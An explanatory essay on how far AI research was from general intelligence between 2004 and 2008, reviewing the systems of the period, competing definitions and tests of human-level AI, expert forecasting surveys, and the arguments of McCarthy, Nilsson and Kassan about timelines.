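# How far AI research was from general intelligence in 2004 to 2008: what was judged then and what is judged now

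## What AI could do in the mid-2000s, and what "general intelligence" meant

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. John McCarthy named the field in his proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Fifty years later, researchers had built many machines that each did one thing well, but none that did many things, and they disagreed about how long that would last. Goertzel and Pennachin discussed estimates of when general intelligence would be achieved in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection of papers they edited. Among scientists who thought it possible, the most optimistic serious estimates they had heard were five to ten years, and the most pessimistic were centuries.

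The field had a well-known history of failed predictions going back to the 1950s. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's (2007) joked about AI's "seemingly genetic propensity to overpromise".

### What the systems could do

The most famous result of the period came from a race for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Fifteen finalists qualified, but nobody won. According to a 2005 news report, *Stanford Beats Odds, Wins Robo Race*, no vehicle got past mile seven of the 150-mile course. In October 2005 DARPA ran a second race, over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. DARPA's own account, *Grand Challenge*, gives the winning time as 6 hours and 53 minutes. Orenstein (2005), in *Computerized Car Is Champ*, put the winner's average speed at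 19.1 miles per hour.

The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen modified by Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford University. Its software could not locate the road with certainty, so it worked with probabilities. Thrun told a journalist that a robot "has to guess" where the road is, whereas a pocket calculator's inputs and results are certain (Bradbury, 2006, *It's a no-brainer*). Going from mile seven to the finish line in eighteen months was fast progress, but only on desert roads. DARPA set its next contest on city streets, with other traffic and road-blocks.

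Machine translation had improved in a similar way. Peter Norvig of Google said in July 2006 at AI@50, a conference that Dartmouth hosted for the anniversary, that programs could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy. Nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic or needed to. Such a program uses texts that exist in both languages to estimate how likely a phrase in one is to be the translation of a phrase in the other. It uses English text alone to estimate how likely each sequence of English words is. It then picks the English sentence with the best combined score.

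AAAI (2006), the field's professional society in the United States, listed several AI successes in a press release, and each program did one job. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Household superstores sold robot vacuum cleaners. The Nasdaq stock exchange used a program to search thousands of news stories and company filings for signs of trading worth investigating. Another program checked hardware designs before manufacture, and AAAI credited it with saving IBM over $100 million in a decade, though a press release is weak evidence for that figure.

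### What they could not do

No program could hold an open conversation. Voice-recognition software turned speech into text, as Bradbury noted, but could not discuss what the speaker had said. Programs entered in conversation contests mostly deflected questions. When one researcher told a program his daughter's name and immediately asked for it back, the program asked whether she was a big part of his problem. Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, told a meeting of senior AI researchers in July 2006 that dictation with an unlimited vocabulary was a solved problem but that machines were still far from human-level recognition, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

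Computer vision had the same gap. Some digital cameras used AI to steady the picture, but none could identify what was in it. Laboratory programs did better than these consumer products on narrow categories such as faces, but they couldn't reliably recognize everyday objects in arbitrary scenes either.

No system could carry a skill to a new task, which is the limit that matters most here. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of a 2009 workshop, used Deep Blue as the standard example. Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world, but people would have had to reprogram much of it to apply its skill to any other problem.

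*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, ends with a chart that Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI since the 1960s, credited to an idea from his fellow researcher Peter Hart. One axis gives the date and the other gives the age of a person whose performance a machine could match. A 40-year-old diagnostician appears near 1970, a 20-year-old hot-rod driver at 2005, and a ten-year-old human at a date marked only with question marks. Machines had first acquired expert judgement on narrow matters, and they still could not do the things any child can do.

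### A field of specialties

The way researchers divided the work was part of the explanation. The AI@50 programme, which SemiWiki (2018) reprinted, had separate sessions for models of thinking, for network models, and for language and cognition. People in different areas often did not collaborate, and they had no common theory of intelligence or learning. Sloman's *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (2006) dated the fragmentation to the 1970s and explained that problems had turned out to contain deep sub-problems, and that keeping up with even one of these was hard enough for a researcher.

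Specialisation produced tools that biologists, geologists and businesses were using. Nilsson's slides list more than twenty, from methods for searching through possible moves to ones for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. He then observed that little work was under way toward human-level AI, and asked why.

Researchers did not know whether combining AI's separate components would produce general intelligence. In his AAAI presidential address, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) argued that components that are not intelligent in isolation can produce intelligent behaviour when they work together, so the field should focus on integration and return to its original mission. Sloman doubted that results from the separate fragments of AI would fit into one human-like system at all, and proposed working backwards from detailed scenarios of what such a system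 should do. Neither had a working example. Nilsson asked his students whether some combination of skills such as game playing would produce human-level AI, and asked the same about processes such as planning and learning. He answered that they would have to wait and see.

### Logic against statistics

Researchers also disagreed about method. In the logical approach, people write knowledge down as explicit statements, and the machine draws conclusions from them using rules of inference. The best-known example was Cyc, a store of more than one million common-sense assertions, according to Dr. Dobb's. It included the facts that trees are usually outdoors and that people stop buying things once they die. From the second fact, a program can conclude that a dead customer will not renew a magazine subscription, even though nobody entered that conclusion. In the statistical approach, the programmer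 instead supplies examples and a way of estimating probabilities from them, and the program gives the answer with the highest estimated probability.

Speakers at AI@50 disagreed about whether logic or probability was the better basis for AI. Ronald Brachman said that much of AI had been based on an idea in the 1956 proposal, that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning. McCarthy still preferred logic. The mathematician David Mumford said that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced brittle logic over the previous fifty years. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said that statistics had taken over his specialty because it worked.

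Ambiguous sentences show most easily why the statistical approach worked. Daniel Bobrow, who had written language programs since the early 1960s, gave the AAAI meeting the sentence "the duck is ready to eat", which can mean that the duck is hungry or that it is cooked. Ambiguities like this arise at every level of analysis and multiply, so ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 readings. A program can't reason through them all, but it can use estimates from data to discard the unlikely ones early. According to the notes by Chao and Aggarwal, the result comes fast but is not necessarily right.

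Bobrow thought this drawback was serious. In his view, understanding something means being right about the particular case, not just right on average. Pat Langley made a related argument at Dartmouth, that researchers who wanted human-level AI should return to studying human psychology. Norvig was content with whatever worked, human-like or not. Others at the conference put their hopes in neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells.

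The results favored Charniak and Mumford, since systems that worked with probabilities had done best at translation, dictation and the desert race. But these results were much weaker evidence about which method would lead to general intelligence, because no statistical system of 2006 could move from one task to another any better than a logical one could.

### Human-level AI and AGI

Two names for the goal were in use. *Human-level AI* was the usual phrase among academic researchers such as McCarthy and Nilsson. It means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it. (McCarthy, as Bradbury paraphrased him, meant machines that really have a mind, which is a stronger demand and a harder one to check.)

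The term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, was used mainly by a small community that wanted to build it directly and soon. Goertzel and Pennachin presented it in their preface as a name for work that had not had one. They meant, loosely, systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". *Narrow AI*, by contrast, is a program for one specific task, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. Most AI research of the time was narrow by this definition, including everything that had made the news.

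They avoided the academic phrase because people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so "human level" is not one level, and because it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine built very differently from a person. The objection is fair, but their own definition has the opposite weakness of setting no level at all. A machine that could learn any new task about as well as a ten-year-old would arguably be an AGI, but nobody would call it human-level AI if the job were accounting. By the end of the decade the distinction had blurred, and Adams and colleagues wrote of "human-level artificial general intelligence".

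### Three yardsticks

A forecast needs some way to tell that the event has happened. Three yardsticks were available, and they put the goal at different distances.

The oldest is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses in text with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The test is attractively broad because the judge may raise any subject, but it gives only a yes or no, so the designers of a program that fails cannot learn from the result how close it came or what to fix. Few serious researchers were trying to pass it. In 2006 a program named Joan won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, because judges found it the most humanlike entrant, a much lower standard than passing the test.

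Nilsson proposed a replacement in 2005, the *employment test*. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the central passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson deliberately chose difficult examples from an American list of more than 1,500 job titles, including computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

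Two details of the test affect any date attached to it. First, MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with advanced AI, points out that Nilsson later softened the condition, requiring only that machines have the potential to automate the jobs, not that they have actually replaced workers. Second, a thousand narrow programs, one for each job, would raise the fraction just as a single general learner would. Nilsson saw this loophole and argued for building systems that could be taught any of the jobs.

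The last yardstick is functional equivalence to a brain, meaning that a machine's parts do what a brain's parts do, so that the whole does what the brain does. This appealed to people who wanted a measure based on counting. Steve Furber of Manchester University was building a network of one million artificial neurons, slightly more than a bumblebee has. He told Bradbury that the human brain has around 100 billion, so his prototype would have one neuron for every 100,000 in the brain. That ratio measures only the gap in hardware. Furber said that most of the problem was knowing how the neurons connect, where there were still huge gaps in knowledge.

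A program with no body that no judge could tell from a person in a text conversation would pass the Turing test. It would fail the employment test, because at least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, including dishwashing, need hands. Whether it is equivalent to a brain depends on what happens inside it, which the judge can't learn from the conversation. Two researchers using different tests in 2006 could therefore have agreed about every existing and future machine and still have given different dates for human-level AI.

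## What the surveys of 2005 to 2009 found

Four surveys from 2005 to 2009 give a rough picture of how far away people thought human-level AI was. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive, lists only one earlier survey, Donald Michie's 1972 poll. Typical answers ranged from about 2040 to more than fifty years away, and at one conference two in five voters answered "never". But each surveyor asked about a different event, so some of the spread comes from differences in the questions.

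### Late dates and "never"

The latest median date came from a 2005 survey by William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder. He listed 76 advances that might come from combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and asked 26 contributors to reports on the subject to estimate a date for each. Their median date for having the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*.

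The median date for machines equivalent to a brain was 2085, later than for anything else on the list. The median was 2050 for a complete map of the brain's connections, and 2070 for an account of human beliefs and desires as well-defined computational processes. The respondents seem to have thought of brain science as the route to such machines, although Bainbridge collected only dates, not reasons. They weren't sceptical about AI in general, since they expected that by 2025 many people would carry an AI adviser that understood their emotions.

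Few of the 26 worked in AI. AI Impacts looked up a few contributors, chosen arbitrarily, and found a division director at the National Science Foundation, someone from a defence agency and someone from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. The 2085 date is therefore evidence of what well-informed technologists in other fields believed.

The most pessimistic answers came from AI@50, the Dartmouth anniversary conference of July 2006. One of its three aims was to project where AI was going or should go (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). The audience answered the organisers' multiple-choice questions on wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three of the first day's questions in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

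On the most relevant question, voters had to choose the earliest time at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years and 14 chose 26 to 50 years, so only 19% chose a date up to 2056. Fifty voters (41%) chose "more than 50 years", and another 50 (41%) chose "never". The question also favoured early dates, because it asked for the earliest date rather than the most likely one.

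The wording closely follows the conjecture in the proposal for the 1956 workshop. Two in five voters at the workshop's anniversary apparently thought machines would never do what the proposal described.

It is not clear that they meant this, because they answered a similar question quite differently. On the same day the organisers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters said never. (On understanding the brain's basic mental steps, 19 of 89 said never.) Many voters therefore believed that science would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The lower turnout on the architecture question can't explain the gap. If the 110 were all among the 123 who answered the intelligence question, at least 22 of the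 50 who answered "never" to it held both opinions, even if all 13 people who dropped out were among those 50.

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested voters may have taken the question to be partly about whether machines can be conscious. Someone who expects machines to do all human intellectual work, but without having experiences, could then sensibly vote "never". Another explanation is that the question said "every", so the answer is "never" if even one aspect of human intelligence cannot be simulated, however much a machine can do. The votes fit both explanations, but some voters may simply have thought human-level AI impossible.

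It is also unclear who voted. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the voters as a "handpicked" group of academic AI researchers. Müller, who was there, and Bostrom list many prominent researchers, including every living participant of the 1956 workshop, but also a few theoreticians and a set of DARPA-funded graduate students. Muehlhauser thought that many of the voters were probably students. Without a breakdown of the votes, nobody can tell whether the senior researchers were more or less pessimistic than the students.

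### Dates before 2050

Two surveyors went to people who already took AGI seriously, and both got earlier dates.

Bruce Klein worked for Novamente, a company trying to build AGI, and for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In 2007 he ran an online survey with one question, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" The median of the 888 answers was between 2030 and 2050.

Klein's survey of 888 people was by far the largest of the period, though it is very weak evidence of what experts thought. A random sample of that size would measure an evenly split opinion to within about three percentage points, but Klein's respondents weren't a random sample of any population of experts. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes them only as "friends" of an unspecified kind. A larger sample doesn't correct for the bias in how respondents were chosen.

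The AGI-09 survey is much smaller but more informative, because its organisers asked for probabilities and recorded some of the respondents' reasoning. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers working directly on general intelligence. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research.

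The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats each person's "best guess" as the 50% date, though one respondent seems to have meant something else by it. The test was also loosely defined. When respondents asked which version was meant, the surveyors told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes using tricks.

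The surveyors asked about three other milestones: passing a third-grade school exam (the level of a nine-year-old), doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceeding human intelligence. The median 50% date was 2030 for the exam and 2045 for the Nobel-quality research. These medians follow the order of human development, but they conceal disagreement among respondents about that order and about what intelligence consists of. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another said that progress in language processing might get a program through the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

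*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that respondents also disagreed strongly about timing, although most expected human-level AI within the coming decades. Even the most pessimistic gave at least one milestone a 10% or greater chance of being reached in that time.

The surveyors asked respondents to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, but this moved their predicted dates by only a few years. (A typing error changed the sum to $1 billion on some forms, so the results mix answers about both amounts.) Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several expected massive funding to slow the field down, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Several also pointed to well-funded programmes that had followed one approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer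 project.

Goertzel and colleagues argued that this scepticism was very likely sincere, since the respondents would gain most from the money. But they might not have gained. Many feared that the money would be poorly targeted, and researchers outside the mainstream had good reason to expect a crash programme to choose someone else's approach. The respondents' answers are better evidence that they thought theory was missing than of what $100 billion would have done.

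### Two conferences in Oxford

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Its speakers were experts on many kinds of disaster, not specifically on AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For deaths caused by superintelligent AI (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities), the median guess was 10% for at least a million dead, 5% for at least a billion dead and 5% for human extinction.

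For AI, the median probability was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so participants apparently thought that a disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. The pattern was different for other dangers. For example, participants gave nuclear war a 30% chance of killing a million people but only a 1% chance of killing everyone.

This estimate implies a minimum probability that superintelligent AI will exist before 2100, since it can't kill a million people by then unless it exists. Anyone who gave the deaths a 10% chance should have given the AI's existence at least a 10% chance, and possibly a much higher one if they thought the AI would probably be harmless. The minimum is uncertain, though, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could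 have lowered the medians but not raised them.

In January 2011 the institute surveyed another conference, on machine intelligence, which provides a check on whether the AGI-09 dates were stable. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, from about 41% of the participants. Respondents estimated when there would be a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Among those who gave usable dates, the medians were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Two others thought such a machine was impossible.

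Compared with the Turing-test dates from AGI-09, the 50% date was ten years later and the 90% date was 75 years later. Part of the difference comes from a harder target, since a machine with scientific creativity is closer to the Nobel milestone, for which the AGI-09 medians were 2045 and 2100. Compared with those medians, the 50% date was only five years later, but the 90% date was still fifty years later. The 50% dates were therefore fairly stable, while it is hard to see what anyone could have known in 2011 that would distinguish 2100 from 2150 as the 90% date.

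The stability of these answers is weak evidence of their accuracy, because answers all shaped by one well-known forecast would agree just as closely whether or not it was right. Müller and Bostrom note that many of the same people attended both conferences. In *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Anders Sandberg, blogging as Anders3, remarked that the people who answer such surveys seem to share a fairly similar mental model. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* attributes most of the agreement between surveys to people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions.

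### Why the results cannot be pooled

| Survey | Event | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | The means exist to build a machine functionally equivalent to a human brain | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 people at an AI conference, some of them students | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
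| Klein, 2007 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 888 people online, "friends" of the surveyor | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Superintelligent AI kills at least a million people before 2100 | People at a conference on catastrophic risks, number not reported | Median probability 10% |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AI passes the Turing test | 21 people at an AGI conference | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
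| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | A machine can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

An average of these results would have no clear meaning as a forecast, because the surveys asked different questions. One person could consistently expect a program to pass the Turing test in 2040 (the median answer at AGI-09) and to surpass people at all intellectual work in 2050 (close to the median in Klein's survey), expect neuroscience to explain the brain in 2085 (the median in Bainbridge's survey), and think no machine will ever be conscious (a "never" at Dartmouth).

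The answers also differ in kind. A 50% date from AGI-09 is the year by which a respondent thinks success is as likely as not. Bainbridge and Klein asked only when, and a person might answer with the most likely year or with a year by which they feel fairly sure. Those two years can be decades apart for someone who thinks the 2040s most likely but allows for long delays. The Dartmouth median falls in the category "more than 50 years", so 2056 is only its lower limit.

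Who answered the surveys also matters, because AGI researchers are likely to give early dates. AI Impacts gives two reasons: people who think a goal is close are more likely to take up work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers had also thought harder about the question than almost anyone else. Correcting for their optimism would require an estimate of its size, which none of these surveys provides.

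The same worry applies to the pessimists, though people raise it less often. Most researchers at Dartmouth had built careers on narrow problems, and someone who thought general intelligence was twenty years away would have had reason to work on something else.

### A split between communities

The surveys support the claim that opinion differed between communities. People around the AGI movement mostly gave dates before or near the middle of the century. Most of the voters at Dartmouth, and the median technologist in Bainbridge's group, put the goal beyond 2050 or ruled it out. Goertzel and colleagues read the evidence more optimistically, comparing their own survey with Klein's and the Dartmouth poll and concluding that in all three a significant number of informed people thought AGI likely around mid-century. That description is generous for the Dartmouth poll, where it refers to 23 of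 123 voters.

It is much less certain how deep the split went. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked several groups the same question, so the answers all concern the same event. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition close to Nilsson's employment test. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people at AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors. Ten years is a small difference, and only 4% of respondents across all the groups said the chance would never reach 50%.

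The phrase "every other aspect" may therefore explain much of the pessimism at Dartmouth. But only 29 of the hundred authors replied, compared with 72 of the 111 people at the AGI conferences, and researchers who think human-level AI is a silly subject are likely to ignore a survey about it. Opinion may also have shifted in the six years since Dartmouth. The later survey gives good reason to doubt that the gap was as wide as the raw answers suggest, but it is too weak to show that the gap was only ten years.

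Nobody took a representative sample of AI researchers between 2005 and 2009. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the surveys for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, found that the respondents in most of them were mainly people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people the surveyor had not chosen by any objective rule. The only exception he allowed was the 2013 poll of the most-cited authors. A representative sample would have been possible, since the field had professional societies with membership lists and conferences with published authors, and later surveyors got answers from hundreds of researchers at a time by polling conference authors. In 2006 the claim that most AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least fifty years away may well have been true, but the best numerical support for it was a show of hands at one conference.

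## The view that general intelligence was many decades away, or would never come

Four in five voters at the Dartmouth anniversary in 2006 thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate human intelligence, or would never manage it, but nobody asked them why. Most of the researchers and critics who gave reasons started from the fact that nobody knew how to build a general intelligence, but they drew different conclusions. McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict the date. Nilsson thought the work might take another fifty years or longer. Peter Kassan, a computer scientist writing for the magazine *Skeptic*, concluded that the effort was futile.

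### Missing ideas

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that a few people expected to reach human-level AI by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. Most AI researchers, he said, believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would reach human-level AI.

McCarthy thought human-level AI required an unknown number of further discoveries, so one could not estimate its arrival by adding up the time needed for known steps. In a lecture at Stanford in March 2004, McCarthy (2004) answered the question of when it would come with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." His slides for another talk, *Dartmouth and Beyond*, compare AI with genetics, where the genetic code was discovered a hundred years after Mendel's work. A biologist of Mendel's day could not have forecast that interval, because nobody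 yet knew what genes were made of.

McCarthy's argument supports uncertainty about the date rather than a late date. His range starts at five years, so his reasoning counts equally against confident predictions of "not this century" and "by 2029". He had no doubt that human-level AI was possible.

McCarthy could also name some of the missing ideas. His main example in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, written in the 1990s and printed in 2007, was a physics exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But the student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To grade these answers, an examiner has to know about falling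 bodies, shadows, string and janitors, and nobody could list in advance everything that might be relevant.

Existing programs worked only because a person had made such a list for them. MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial blood infections, did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, doctors or death, so its users had to supply the common sense.

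McCarthy wanted programs to decide for themselves what was relevant, which he thought required several abilities that nobody knew how to provide in general. A program must be able to draw a conclusion and later withdraw it. For example, a builder asked for a birdcage should assume the bird can fly until the customer mentions it is a penguin. A program must also reason with concepts that have no exact boundary. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is still true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953. Finally, a program must absorb new facts without a programmer redesigning it. In *Dartmouth and Beyond*, McCarthy added that probably several important problems had yet to be discovered.

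McCarthy claimed that these problems would face any approach, including neural networks. He seems right that a machine would need the abilities involved however it was built, since one that can't withdraw a mistaken conclusion can't do most human jobs. But researchers didn't necessarily have to understand each ability before a machine could have it. McCarthy conceded in the 2004 lecture that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone gaining that understanding. His list of unsolved problems was therefore much stronger evidence of how far away general intelligence was if people had to write the reasoning down in logic, as in his own approach, than if a machine could learn to reason.

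He separately argued that a program can learn only what its internal format can represent, and that almost all learning programs of the time had very limited formats. A program that sorts customers into good and bad credit risks will never learn what a loan is, however many customers it sees. This objection doesn't assume that anyone writes the knowledge by hand. But it didn't address how hard it would be to build a learning program with a richer format than those of 2007.

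McCarthy also said flatly that more of the same would not be enough. His examples were another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed, more facts of the same kind in Cyc, and bigger neural networks. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. His evidence was that people still easily beat programs at some tasks, such as playing Go. Human players divide a Go position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. Programmers did not know how to make a computer do this, and despite considerable effort their programs played very badly.

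McCarthy took every such case as proof that "the program designers lack understanding of the intellectual mechanisms". This inference works for a hand-written program, which can do only what its designers understood well enough to write down. But a program that learns might play poorly because it had too little practice or too small a network.

### What the founders expected in 2006

Five participants in the 1956 workshop spoke at the Dartmouth anniversary, and they disagreed about what AI would be like in 2056. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by then, and was more optimistic than most of the audience. He also claimed that nobody could predict the date. These statements are in some tension, although someone can consistently think that fifty years will probably be enough and that it could take five hundred.

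Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, expected that by 2056 computers would do more planning and incorporate feelings, but would not reach the human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, and hoped people would always control them. Ray Solomonoff, who had gone to the 1956 workshop to argue for the importance of machine learning, disagreed with both. He said really smart machines were not far off and the danger was political, because disruptive technologies give individuals and governments power they can misuse.

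Marvin Minsky gave no date. He said that significant progress needed a few bright researchers who pursued their own good ideas instead of repeating what their advisers had done, but that too few students were doing so and many were leaving for business or law. He also complained that too many AI researchers worked on whatever was popular and published only their successes. He said that AI could not become a science until researchers published their failures too.

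McCarthy agreed with Minsky that new ideas tend to come from individuals. In *Dartmouth and Beyond* he proposed five-year fellowships for individual graduate students and new PhDs, normally with no progress reports, because he thought individuals were more likely than committees to find the new ideas. If both men were right, the arrival date of general intelligence depended partly on how many people worked independently on the central problem, which made it even harder to predict.

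The five answers are weak evidence about when general intelligence would arrive. The speakers knew the field's history as well as anyone, but they had no shared method of forecasting, and their answers ranged from "not far off" to "very unlikely ever". Their disagreement does count against the idea that long experience in AI led naturally to pessimism, since the most optimistic of the five had worked on AI for as long as the others.

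### Nilsson's case for teachable systems

When Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005, he argued that researchers should try to pass it by building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. He called these general systems "educable".

The length of his job list supports this. Covering 1,500 job titles with special-purpose programs would take about 1,500 projects, plus another for each new job. Developers of a teachable system do the hard part once, and then only have to teach it each job. This argument doesn't depend on any particular design for the system, but it implies that the field was mostly doing the wrong work, since nearly all of its successes were special-purpose programs.

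In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had moved from general problem-solvers to specialised "performance programs", and claimed that it was beginning to move back. The new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. By his own account, the change he had hoped for had not come by 2008, when he told students that little work was under way toward human-level AI.

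He offered an explanation in *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk he gave about fifty years after the field began. It compares AI research to climbing an unconquered peak. The climbers' equipment is methods such as reinforcement learning and probabilistic networks, which became so useful that many climbers gave up the climb to work on problems in biology, business and defence. Most of those who remained agreed that they would have to combine several routes and that the climb might take another fifty years or longer.

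If Nilsson was right, progress had been slow in the previous decades both because the problem was hard and because few people were working on it. Anyone who projected the past rate forward was therefore assuming that the number of people would stay small. More people might have brought general intelligence sooner, though not much sooner if the ideas they needed were as hard to find as McCarthy thought.

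Nilsson told his students in 2008 that, besides programming particular skills and processes, researchers had tried to imitate the brain, simple animals and biological evolution. A few had tried to educate a simple, childlike program, which Turing had proposed decades earlier. Nilsson did not say which approach would succeed, or whether the field needed more tools. McCarthy expected the childlike program to work eventually, but said that existing programs could not learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, and did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

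### Kassan's case that the task was hopeless

In *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), Kassan went much further. He divided AI into attempts to imitate the brain, to manipulate symbols and to build robots, and argued that all three had failed and would keep failing.

Kassan used arithmetic to argue against imitating the brain. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a program needed only one line of code for each, it would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which had some 40 million lines. Larger software projects fail more often, so he put the chance of completing this one at effectively zero. He added that the program would contain about 20 trillion errors even at the lowest error rates anyone had observed.

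The calculation assumes that people write the program line by line. Kassan noticed that the program itself might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data about each synapse, but he dismissed the distinction between program and data as unimportant. His conclusion depends on that distinction, because his failure and error rates come from projects in which programmers typed the code, whereas a learning program sets its own numbers from examples. Such programs already existed, including the statistical translators of 2006.

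Kassan had better evidence in the worm *C. elegans*. It has just over 300 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, and scientists had mapped them all and studied them for some forty years, but nobody had made a computer model of its nervous system. In a 2018 essay, *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reported that researchers still could not simulate how those cells produce much of the worm's behaviour. This is strong evidence that nobody was close to copying a human brain, but it has no direct bearing on machines that work differently from brains.

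Kassan's argument about testing concerns learned programs in particular. A tester can compare an ordinary program with its specification, but a neural network trained to recognise a pattern has no detailed specification, and nobody can find the faulty line and correct it. Nobody can try every input either, since even a grid of eight by eight black or white squares has about 18 quintillion possible patterns. These points are true, but they show only that nobody can guarantee how such a program will behave. Examiners can't test a human driver on every possible view of a road either, so they use a sample.

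On language, Kassan borrowed a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", the word "they" means the group. If "feared" replaces "advocated", it means the committee. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know something about committees and demonstrators to tell what "they" means. Kassan thought this made the problem circular for programs, because a program must analyse a sentence's grammar before it can understand the sentence, but must understand the sentence before it can analyse its grammar.

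The circle affects only a program that has to finish the grammar before it starts on the meaning. A program that compares whole readings and picks the most probable one avoids it. Any method still needs knowledge of the world, and in 2007 McCarthy thought that programmers could supply such knowledge only for very limited subjects.

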